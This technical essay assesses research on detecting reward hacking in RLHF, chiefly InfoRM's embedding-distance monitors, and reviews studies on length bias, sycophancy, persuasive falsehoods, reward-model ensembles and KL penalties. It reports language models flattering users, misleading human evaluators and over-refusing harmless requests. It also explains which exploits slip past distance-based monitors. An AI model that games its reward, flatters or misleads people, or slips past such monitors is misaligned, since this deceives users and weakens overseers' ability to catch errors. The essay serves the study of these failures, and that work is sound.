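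The index also depends on how the hacks are arranged. In its usual implementation, DBSCAN gives all isolated points one shared "noise" label, and Miao and colleagues' pseudocode treats every label as a cluster. Twenty isolated hacks scattered in all directions around the SFT answers would then share a single centre, possibly in the middle of the SFT answers, and add almost nothing to the index. The index works best when the hacks bunch together, as they would if the policy kept repeating the same few phrases. The researchers list two other drawbacks. The index reacts with some delay, and developers have to generate answers to test prompts to calculate it.

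### The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability

The 2025 measure, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), tests each answer separately. If the SFT embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the embedding has dimensions. Each squared distance then has a p-value, the probability that an SFT answer would lie at least that far out. The MOP is the share of the policy's answers with a p-value below 0.01.

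With 128 dimensions, a typical SFT answer lies at a distance of about 11.3, and the test flags anything beyond about 13.0. An answer can therefore count as an outlier when it is only 15% farther out than a typical one.

The threshold also flags about 1% of ordinary answers by design. If a policy wrote exactly like the SFT model, the test would still flag about 100 of its 10,000 answers, so an MOP of 1% is not a sign of hacking. If 100 of the 10,000 answers were hacks and the test caught them all, it would flag about 199 answers, about half of them ordinary.

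In a footnote, Miao and colleagues say they first apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the embeddings, "making reward-hacked responses more distinguishable as outliers". Such a mapping keeps neighbouring points together but can greatly change the distances between other points. If they chose it because it separates hacks from other answers, some of the separation in the MOP comes from that choice and may not carry over to other kinds of hack. Their formula for the distance penalty does not include the mapping, so the answers that the MOP flags are not necessarily the ones penalised most.

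In another footnote, the researchers say they make the embeddings approximately Gaussian by keeping only those inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the distribution. If the SFT embeddings were already Gaussian, this would make little difference. Discarding the farthest 5% in 128 dimensions would raise the share of ordinary answers that the test flags from 1% to about 1.4%.

The filter matters more if the SFT model writes several distinct kinds of answers. Suppose 4% of its answers are poems, which lie apart from the rest, and the filter discards them. A policy that writes poems equally often would then have an MOP of about 5%, even if it never reward hacked. Developers can check for this by calculating the MOP of a fresh, unfiltered sample of SFT answers. If it is well above 1%, the assumptions don't fit.

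### The finding depends on the bottleneck

A developer with an ordinary reward model can't rely on these results. When Miao and colleagues made the same comparison in the embedding space of a standard reward model, they found that outliers "do not reliably indicate reward hacking". They conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's compressed space and that the penalty and the MOP apply only there. In 2024, Miao and colleagues had already reported only a weak correlation between outliers and hacks in reward models without a bottleneck, and they called those models incompatible with their detection method.

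They attribute the difference to the compactness of InfoRM's space. An ordinary embedding has thousands of entries, so an answer can be unusual in many ways that have nothing to do with its quality. Li and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers are consistent with this explanation, because Mahalanobis distance worked better once they limited it to useful directions. The comparison with the standard reward model is also a plot, so it does not prove that no distance would work there. But it means that the 60 successful combinations are not evidence that Mahalanobis distance works when a developer computes it from the last layer of an ordinary reward model.

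Even in InfoRM's space, only Mahalanobis distance separated the hacks. This is slightly surprising, because the bottleneck's penalty should push the embeddings towards an even spread in all directions, and in a perfectly even cloud straight-line and Mahalanobis distance would rank the answers identically. The real cloud must be uneven, and the hacks must stand out in directions where SFT answers hardly vary. Any small change in those directions produces a large Mahalanobis distance, whether or not it is a hack. The result also casts some doubt on the Cluster Separation Index, which uses straight-line distance, although it measures to the nearest SFT answer.

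Another limit is that in the 2024 plots, and in a 2025 comparison on Llama 2 7B, the policies with the most outliers were trained against an ordinary reward model, and InfoRM only supplied the embeddings. Policies trained against InfoRM produced far fewer outliers, and the researchers report that InfoRM eliminated hacking altogether on helpful prompts. Most outliers in these plots are therefore answers that an ordinary reward model overrated, and InfoRM may have scored them correctly.

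This makes the experiments a reasonable test of InfoRM as an outside monitor of a policy that is not rewarded for fooling it. The penalty, however, subtracts a distance in InfoRM's space from InfoRM's own reward, so the hacks that matter there are answers that InfoRM overrates, and the experiments contain few of these.

### The hacks that GPT-4 looked for

GPT-4's labels determine which points in the plots count as hacks. Miao and colleagues give GPT-4 a prompt and an answer, and ask whether the answer meets any of three criteria:

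- Redundancy: the answer severely repeats similar sentences.
- Over-cautiousness: the answer refuses an ordinary request because of excessive concern about safety.
- Deviation: the answer strays extensively from the question into irrelevant content.

GPT-4 can reply only "Yes", "No" or "Invalid". The criteria come from behaviours that earlier researchers had observed in policies. They were a sensible place to start because there was no established way to identify hacked answers.

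These criteria leave out a lot. Of the invented laundry answers, forty repetitions of "Great question!" would clearly meet the first criterion. The list that begins with a hot tumble dryer would meet none of them, because it doesn't repeat itself, refuse or change the subject. GPT-4 would have no reason to mark it, so the plot would show it as a normal answer close to the SFT answers. The plot would then look like better evidence for the theory because GPT-4 had missed a hack close to the SFT answers. The same would happen with flattery, an invented citation or a persuasive falsehood, as long as the answer was fluent and on topic.

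The criteria also favour answers that are likely to be outliers. A competent SFT model seldom repeats itself at length, refuses a harmless request or strays from the question, so we would expect answers that do these things to lie far from its usual output even if distance had no connection to subtler reward errors.

Refusals are more complicated because whether they are outliers depends on the reference set. The reward models learned partly from comparisons about harmlessness, so a refusal could be far from the SFT answers and still resemble much of the reward models' training data. In that case, the refusal's high score on a harmless request would come from a reward model misapplying something it had learned from many examples, not from unfamiliarity.

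GPT-4 also doesn't see the reward. A reward hack needs a high score, so a repetitive answer with a low score is just a bad answer. The distinction may not change many labels, because most of a policy's answers probably have high scores late in training. But the labels identify three kinds of bad answer and do not measure reward error. The labels may also depend on the wording of the criteria. Miao and colleagues observed in 2024 that GPT-4's judgments of which policy was better changed with the structure of the prompt.

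### How many outliers are hacks?

Recall and precision would show how well the distance detects hacks. Recall is the share of hacks that the distance flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are hacks. When presenting their plots, Miao and colleagues describe the pattern in words and report neither measure.

Readers can't easily estimate them from the plots. Many of the plots use t-SNE, which flattens the embeddings into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, so the gaps between groups don't reliably measure distance. The 2025 paper also plots the distribution of Mahalanobis distances, which avoids this problem. But even a clear separation between hacked and normal answers doesn't determine precision, which also depends on how common hacks are.

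Suppose a policy writes 10,000 answers, and a distance threshold flags 90% of the hacks and 5% of the other answers. The hacks would form a distinct group far out and nearly all of the other answers would overlap with the SFT answers, much as the researchers describe. Precision would still vary enormously:

| Hacks among 10,000 answers | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are hacks |
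|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |

Precision is lowest early in training, when most answers are still fine and a warning would be most useful, and highest once the policy has already collapsed into hacking.

In 2024, Miao and colleagues concluded that outliers are "generally indicative of overoptimized samples", based on their observation that most overoptimized samples lie far from the SFT answers. That observation is evidence of high recall, but the conclusion requires high precision. They made the same inference in 2025 when they equated outliers with hacked answers to argue for the penalty. Their other observation, that normal answers stay close to the SFT answers, does bear on precision, but without counts we can't tell whether 5% or 0.5% of normal answers lie far out. In the first row of the table, lowering that share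 from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision from 27% to 79%.

### Counting outliers to compare methods

In 2025, Miao and colleagues also compared their methods with other reward models. To save money, they based part of this comparison on the outliers each policy produced in InfoRM's space, without asking GPT-4 to label hacks. They tracked the MOP throughout training, and it stayed lowest for InfoRM, with and without the distance penalty.

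For the penalty, this comparison is circular, because the penalty discourages the same answers that the MOP counts, those that lie far out in InfoRM's space. The MOP would fall even if the penalty did not prevent a single hack. Suppose 6% of a policy's answers are repetitive hacks, which gives an MOP of about 7%. With the penalty, the policy learns to flatter the user instead, and 6% of its answers become flattering hacks that lie close to the SFT answers. The MOP drops to 1%, although the policy hacks as often as before.

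Using the MOP to choose the penalty's strength has the same weakness, because a stronger penalty will usually produce fewer outliers. The researchers found that hacking, as measured by the MOP, disappeared once the penalty coefficient reached 0.1. Here they also had some evidence besides the MOP, since GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with that coefficient.

InfoRM without the penalty has a weaker form of this advantage. Its policy trains on a reward that the network computes from the same compressed embedding, although nothing penalizes distance directly. An embedding space from a third reward model would be a fairer basis for comparison.

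### Win rates and simulated preferences

A defender of the method can reply that its policies also do better on a measure that does not involve distance. GPT-4 judged which of two policies' answers most people would prefer, and it saw each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. InfoRM's policies won more comparisons than they lost against most alternatives, and the distance penalty improved the results further.

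Win rates test whether the training worked, but they are a weaker test of whether the outliers were hacks. A win rate is an average over all of a policy's answers, so it can rise even if a penalty prevents 300 good answers along with 500 bad ones. The win rates are also not entirely independent of the hack labels, because Miao and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 for both. A falsehood that convinces GPT-4 would not be labeled a hack and could also win the comparison.

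The 2024 experiments include a check that does not depend on GPT-4. Miao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and in one version of the experiment the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels and then trained policies against the small models. With an ordinary small model, the model's score kept rising in the later stages while the true reward fell, which is reward hacking. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising.

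The simulation is good evidence that the bottleneck reduces hacking, at least when the mistakes in the labels are random rather than the result of a shared bias. Researchers could also use it to test the claim about outliers. Every answer in the simulation has both a learned score and a true one, so they could put the two on a common scale, calculate the error for each answer, and compare it with the answer's distance. This would include near errors as well as far ones, without requiring a list of known hacks. Miao and colleagues used the simulation to test whether InfoRM reduces hacking, and relied on GPT-4's labels to study the outliers.

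The 2025 experiments extend the 2024 result to new language models, but the same researchers ran both, so the 2025 work is not an independent replication. The labelling method also comes from the researchers' earlier work. *Pessimism's Paradox* is by a different group, but it used a different distance and a different reference set, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts theirs.

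## Looking for exploits close to the training data

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find three kinds of hack, all of which produce answers that a competent SFT model rarely writes. Other exploits start when raters reward a feature that doesn't make an answer better. The feature becomes common among preferred answers, and the reward model can learn it from thousands of examples. Verbosity, flattery and persuasive falsehoods can all arise this way. Hardly any of the experiments on these exploits measured embedding distance, so the evidence is mostly indirect, but much of it suggests that they lie close to familiar answers.

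### From a rater's bias to a learned weight

Liu and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward head to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' embeddings. Other things equal, an embedding entry that tends to be larger in the preferred answer gets a positive weight, regardless of why raters preferred that answer.

Suppose one entry records the number of words. Raters compare many pairs of equally good answers that differ by 100 words, and they pick the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, so each extra word adds about 0.004 points. The policy can exploit this mild bias heavily. If τ, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5, then 200 words of padding add 0.81 points and make an answer about five times as likely as an equally good short one. If answers in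 the preference data often differ by 200 words, the padded answer is not unusual.

The same weight also gives an answer with 1,000 extra words a lead of about 4 points, which implies that 98% of raters would choose it. Nobody has compared answers like that, and most raters would probably be annoyed by them. A single bias can therefore create exploits both near the training data and far from it.

An answer's score can also rise a long way before its distance becomes unusual. Suppose the SFT embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution in a 128-entry space and the reward is a weighted sum of the entries, so that only one direction affects the score. A typical answer has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 128, with each direction contributing about 1, and the outlier test described in the previous section flags squared distances above about 168. A policy that changes only the score of an otherwise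 typical answer can raise that score to about 6.4 standard deviations above the SFT average before the test flags the answer. With 4,096 entries, the limit is about 14.6 standard deviations. The best of 10,000 ordinary SFT answers would score only about four standard deviations above the average.

Real policies change more than one thing at a time, and the hacks that Miao and colleagues found were indeed outliers. But a distance measure becomes less sensitive to a shift along any one direction as it covers more directions.

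### Length bias in the training data

Researchers have studied length more than any other exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies from Llama 7B on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels come from upvotes on Stack Exchange's technical question sites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with prompts that made one worse, so no person compared them.

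The researchers wanted to know how much of the policy's gain in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the SFT model's average reward with the policy's in each range. If the policy had improved in other ways, its answers would score higher than SFT answers of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
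|---|---|---|---|
| How often the labels favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
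| Win rate against the SFT model, trained on a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the policy's reward rose by 0.82 points, but by only 0.02 when comparing answers of equal length. The effect was smaller on Stack, partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on how close an answer comes to a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained on the learned reward, which is a poor result for the reward models. The language models that judged these comparisons may also favour long answers, but length alone did not decide the results. The researchers also generated eight SFT answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer on average than the length-trained policy's, yet they won only 48%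 and 52% of comparisons with ordinary SFT answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to fill the extra length with description. Some of the extra length is therefore probably a real improvement.

The labels favour longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favour them strongly. To find out why, the researchers tracked how confidently the reward model predicted each training comparison, and found that it had almost no confidence on most of them. Its confident predictions, including many of the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. The model seems to have learned length as an easy pattern in place of harder ones. Balancing the WebGPT data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, removed the correlation, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.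 Balancing worked much better on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy.

One run suggests that policies exploit length near the training data. Singhal and colleagues tripled the strength of the KL penalty, which held the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens, only 20 more than the SFT average and well below the 169-token average in the preference data. The reward gain shrank to 0.20 points, but about 85% of it still came from length, so the policy did not need unusually long answers to benefit from the bias. The RLCD run offers no such evidence, because the stronger penalty did not shorten its answers, which averaged 97 tokens against 59 for the SFT model.

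### Length drift beyond the training data

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* provides contrary evidence. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy still implies a reward for each answer, equal to τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing that answer and the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons and on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts.

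Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 against 75.7 tokens in the Anthropic data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit data), but the policies wrote answers about twice as long. Length had little or no correlation with the implied reward on the preference data, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the policies' own answers. Park and colleagues conclude that the policies exploit length where the reward extrapolates beyond its training data. If this is right, a distance score has a good chance of catching this exploit.

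This may not generalize to ordinary reward models. The correlations in Singhal and colleagues' table imply that length explained roughly 30% to 50% of the variation in reward among answers to a single prompt. Park and colleagues found a similar share only among the policies' answers. Singhal and colleagues also show the relationship on WebGPT among the SFT model's answers, which would be the reference set for many distance scores. Length probably also varies more when a policy writes long answers, and a wider spread raises the share of variation that length explains even if the reward per token is unchanged.

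*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO's optimization process is sensitive to length. A modified version of DPO shortened answers by 10% to 40% and performed better in the experiments. Some of the lengthening that Park and colleagues observed may therefore come from the training method rather than from extrapolation.

Even an answer twice the average length need not be an outlier. In the Reddit data, the length of preferred answers has a standard deviation of 13.9 tokens, so such an answer is 2.7 standard deviations above the average. If length took up one direction of a 128-dimensional embedding space, this would raise a typical distance from 11.3 to about 11.6, well below the outlier threshold of 13.0. In the Anthropic data, where lengths vary much more, such an answer is only about 1.1 standard deviations above the average.

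Miao and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on how a distance penalty affects answer length. They tracked average length on two sets of prompts while training Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning. Policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained against an ordinary reward model, and adding the distance penalty shortened them further, with no drop in win rates.

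InfoRM's part in this is a little surprising, because its bottleneck keeps information that predicts the raters' choices, and length does predict them. This may be because the bias is weak. A rule that agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time, as on WebGPT, carries only about 0.007 nats of information about each choice (nats are the units of information for natural logarithms). With β at 0.1, the bottleneck benefits from storing a feature only if the information the feature gives about the choice exceeds a tenth of the information needed to store it. A weak bias can easily fall below this threshold, but the bottleneck would keep a strong one along with the real signs of quality.

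The effect of the penalty shows that some of the increase in answer length came with larger distances in InfoRM's space. Length itself may not have caused those distances, because a policy that repeats itself or strays from the question also writes longer answers.

A distance score can detect length drift once answers are longer than nearly all of the reference answers, or once the policy fills the extra length with text that is unusual in other ways. It misses drift within the reference set's range of lengths, where the reward model has learned the most about length from raters. Where that range ends depends on the choice of reference set. On WebGPT, the standard policy's answers averaged 230 tokens, far above the SFT average of 100, and the two sets of answers hardly overlapped in length. The preference data averaged 169 tokens, so a score based on it would flag less of the drift.

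### Raters who like agreement

Sycophancy is behaviour that seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user. A logistic regression on these features predicted which answer people preferred in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

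With the others held constant, each feature changed the probability that people preferred an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer an answer. A six-point effect is about the size of the length bias in WebGPT, which accounted for most of the policy's gain.

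Sharma and colleagues then used the reward model that Anthropic had trained for Claude 2 to score answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and against a correction that explained the mistake. The agreeing answer scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the problem, because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 according to another reward model, while the bare correction had no explanation. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

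Crowd workers who saw the same kinds of answers usually preferred the helpful correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes came from being persuaded rather than from enjoying agreement with their own views. People who do hold the misconceptions might find the agreeing answer even more attractive.

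Optimizing for the reward model had mixed effects. In one test, the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with the user. This made the answers more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, two forms of sycophancy increased: praising work because the user liked it, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

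OpenAI encountered a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it because the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but testing whether users like a model cannot easily reveal that it pleases them too much. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, and it released the update.

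### Flattery that the reference set already contains

None of these studies measured how far sycophantic answers are from familiar ones, but many are probably close. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the answers that would make up an SFT reference set included flattery.

More recent work suggests that this is common. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available models from five families, at stages from the base model to the released version. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, with or without further training, did so to some extent. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often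 as loosely held ones.

If the reference set already contains flattery, the policy can exploit the reward model without producing a new kind of answer. Suppose the SFT model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 70%. The agreeing answers can still fall in the same region of embedding space as before. The share of answers beyond the outlier threshold would then stay at about 1%, because a distance score depends on where an answer lies, not on how often the policy produces similar answers.

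Flattery might still be detectable from a model's internal states. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The modes produced such similar text that a classifier given only the text identified them 57.8% of the time. Yet from the 14th layer of the language model onwards, a linear boundary separated the modes perfectly. Internal states can therefore contain information about sycophancy that a reader of the answer would miss.

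This helps a developer who has labelled examples more than one who has only a distance score, because a straight line can separate two groups of points that both lie close to the training data. Jain and colleagues also compared kinds of sycophancy with one another, so it is unclear how well the same method would separate sycophantic answers from honest ones. They studied a language model's internal states, whereas the embeddings in a distance score come from a reward model trained on the judgments of raters who sometimes liked the flattery.

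Poor calibration might be another warning sign. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.103 after this training and 0.097 in the original model. A difference this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time, so the experiment does not establish the collapse in the paper's title. The training may have been too weak. Before it began, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted mistake in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests trying longer training next. For now, the result gives developers little reason to expect poor calibration to reveal a sycophantic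 policy.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy. They point out that researchers have not tested whether people perceive the measured answers as sycophantic. Agreeing with a user who is right is not an error, so the number of answers that agree with the user doesn't measure reward error.

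### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters can also reward a falsehood because they fail to notice it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports experiments on question answering and programming in which reinforcement learning raised human approval by making the model better at convincing evaluators, without making its answers more correct.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the learned reward with a perfect one. The question-answering policy earned a reward only for a correct answer, and the programming policy only for code that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering policy had no incentive to explain its answers well, and evaluators often chose "unsure" because its explanations did not convince them. Either approval or correctness can therefore rise without the other. The researchers attribute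 the misleading behaviour to the imperfect training reward, since the perfect reward had fewer such side effects.

A convincing wrong answer can look ordinary to a reward model, because the features that evaluators associate with good answers, such as a clear structure and a plausible explanation, are common in preferred answers. It may differ from a correct answer only by a mistake that the evaluators missed, as in the invented laundry answer that begins with a hot tumble dryer.

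This is only an inference, because the experiments did not measure distances from familiar answers. A policy that learns to mislead might also develop habits that appear in no SFT answer. For example, a programming policy could begin to write code so tangled that evaluators give up checking it, and a distance score might well flag that code.

### Ensembles with a shared error

Developers sometimes train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This disagreement can reveal errors in answers that a distance score did not flag, but only if the models make different errors.

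Suppose five reward models all overrate flattery by two points, and each adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to about 0.22 but leaves the two-point error unchanged. The five scores for a flattering answer differ by about half a point, just as they would for an honest answer. A pessimistic adjustment that subtracts the standard deviation of the five scores would therefore lower the flattering and honest answers' scores by about the same amount.

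*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested two kinds of reward model ensemble, both in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of several generated answers. Both kinds outperformed single reward models. Ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seed, which sets the random starting point for the whole network, generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Reward hacking persisted even with different pretraining seeds, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of answer.

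Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons learn the same rater biases, even if their random seeds differ. Most ensembles have this problem, since developers usually train all the members on one preference dataset. In designs that use less compute, the members also share part of the model. The review of earlier methods in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles in which a single network feeds several reward heads. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when each member had its own small adjustments to the network's weights than when the members differed only in their heads.

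An ensemble can still catch errors that distance misses, particularly when its members have learned different embeddings. But agreement among the members and a short distance from familiar answers are not independent evidence that a score is right, because a large amount of consistently biased data can produce both.

### Large errors at a small KL divergence

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to keep a policy close to the SFT model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that staying close in this sense offers little protection when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. Some policies then gain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from.

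A simple construction shows how. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain kind of overrated answer with probability p. A policy writes such answers with the larger probability δ and otherwise behaves like the SFT model. Its KL divergence is

KL = δ ln(δ/p) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − p))

The penalty depends on the logarithm of p, so it rises slowly as the answers become rarer. If the error grows faster than this penalty, optimization favors ever rarer answers.

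The table compares two invented cases in which the policy has a KL budget of 0.1 nats. The probability that an SFT answer's error exceeds t points is 1/t² with a heavy tail and e^(−t) with a light tail. The average treats each exploited answer's error as exactly t.

| Error of the exploited answers (t) | Heavy tail: share of the policy's answers | Heavy tail: average error they add | Light tail: average error they add |
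|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 12 | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 590 | 0.1 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain hundreds of points on average while more than 99% of its answers stay the same, whereas with the light tail, no policy within this budget can raise the average error by more than about half a point. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, the usefulness of the policy that maximizes the objective grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

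To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues adapted an optimization method to search for text with extreme rewards. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, so the catastrophic case does not seem to describe them. They warn that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, since such distributions are common in real applications. A reward model with light-tailed error can also still have a bias such as the one towards length, which accounted for most of the WebGPT policy's gain even under the stronger KL penalty.

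Closeness in KL divergence is also different from closeness in embedding space. The KL penalty applies to the policy's output probabilities as a whole, so a policy can produce a few extreme answers and still keep the penalty small by leaving the rest unchanged, whereas a distance penalty applies to each answer separately. With a linear reward head, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that an answer at Mahalanobis distance D can score at most D standard deviations above the average SFT answer. An answer that scores 1,000 standard deviations above the average must therefore lie at a distance of at least 1,000, where any reasonable threshold would flag it. This bound is not guaranteed for a nonlinear head, such as InfoRM's.

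## Recognizing good answers that look unfamiliar

A distance score misses some exploits, such as the tumble dryer answer, and flags some good answers, such as the invented couplets about red wine. How much it matters that good answers are flagged depends on how well reward models score unusual answers. If their scores were worthless far from the training data, developers would lose little by distrusting them there. Benchmarks, and studies in which researchers train a reward model on one kind of answer and use it on another, suggest that the scores are often still accurate, though not reliably.

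### Accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks

Miao and colleagues measured how often their reward models picked the correct answer in six collections. Two are held-out parts of the Anthropic comparisons they trained the models on. They class the other four as out-of-distribution. RewardBench and RM-Bench are general tests for reward models, HelpSteer contains people's ratings of answers, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong. The table gives the accuracy of InfoRM, their reward model with the bottleneck, for each of the four language models, and the last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary reward model.

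| Collection | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (out) | 68.7% | 71.2% | 72.1% | 78.5% | 77.3% |
| RM-Bench (out) | 63.3% | 61.5% | 62.2% | 66.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer (out) | 60.2% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| TruthfulQA (out) | 46.9% | 45.3% | 50.4% | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| Anthropic-Helpful (in) | 73.7% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
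| Anthropic-Harmless (in) | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 73.2% | 73.6% |

InfoRM's bottleneck seems to help with unfamiliar material. InfoRM beat the ordinary reward model in all 16 out-of-distribution comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 points, while the two were mostly within half a point of each other on the Anthropic data. With Qwen2.5, InfoRM was more accurate on RewardBench than on held-out comparisons from its own training data, but the other three versions did worse on RewardBench than on either Anthropic collection.

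The Qwen model's higher score on unfamiliar answers doesn't mean it judges them better than familiar ones, because the collections differ in difficulty. Anthropic's labels record the choices of individual raters, who often disagree. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar et al., 2024) cites Anthropic's original paper for a figure of 63% agreement between people. If each rater sides with the majority view with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.63 when p is about 0.755. A perfect reward model would then match a single rater's label only about 75% of the time, so 74.4% may be close to the maximum. Most RewardBench pairs have a clearer right answer, so a perfect reward model should score much higher than 78.5% there.

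TruthfulQA is hard to compare with RewardBench for a different reason. Its multiple-choice questions usually have more than two options, so guessing scores lower than the 50% it gets on RewardBench's pairs. If each question has four options, guessing gets 25%, and a score of 54.5% on TruthfulQA is 29.5 points better than guessing, while 78.5% on RewardBench is 28.5 points better. The model still preferred a wrong answer on almost half of the TruthfulQA questions.

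"Out-of-distribution" is also a label for a whole collection here, and Miao and colleagues report accuracy by collection, not by distance from the reference set. A polite, well-organized reply to an ordinary question from RewardBench may be embedded among the familiar answers, and an eccentric reply from the Anthropic data may lie far from them. The table shows that reward models can judge answers from sources they did not train on, but not how accurate they are beyond a given distance.

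### From one language to another

Wu and colleagues tested a larger change by training a reward model on people's judgments of answers in one language and using it to improve a language model that writes in another. They had ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and of open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. For both tasks, the base model had already learned all of the languages during pretraining, so only the preference data in the new language were missing.

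In the best-of-64 method, the SFT model generated 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model selected one. For summarization, Wu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. Fluent speakers compared the results with ordinary SFT answers, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Task and method | Language of the answers | Win rate with a same-language reward model | Win rate with other-language reward models |
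|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | English | 60.9% | 51.9% to 62.6% |
| Summaries, best of 64 | Spanish | 69.0% | 61.2% to 67.4% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | English | 61.4% | 58.7% to 66.2% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish | 62.7% | 60.6% to 65.9% |
| Dialogue, best of 64 | English | 67.6% | 71.4% (Spanish) |
| Dialogue, best of 64 | Spanish | 56.4% | 52.0% (English) |

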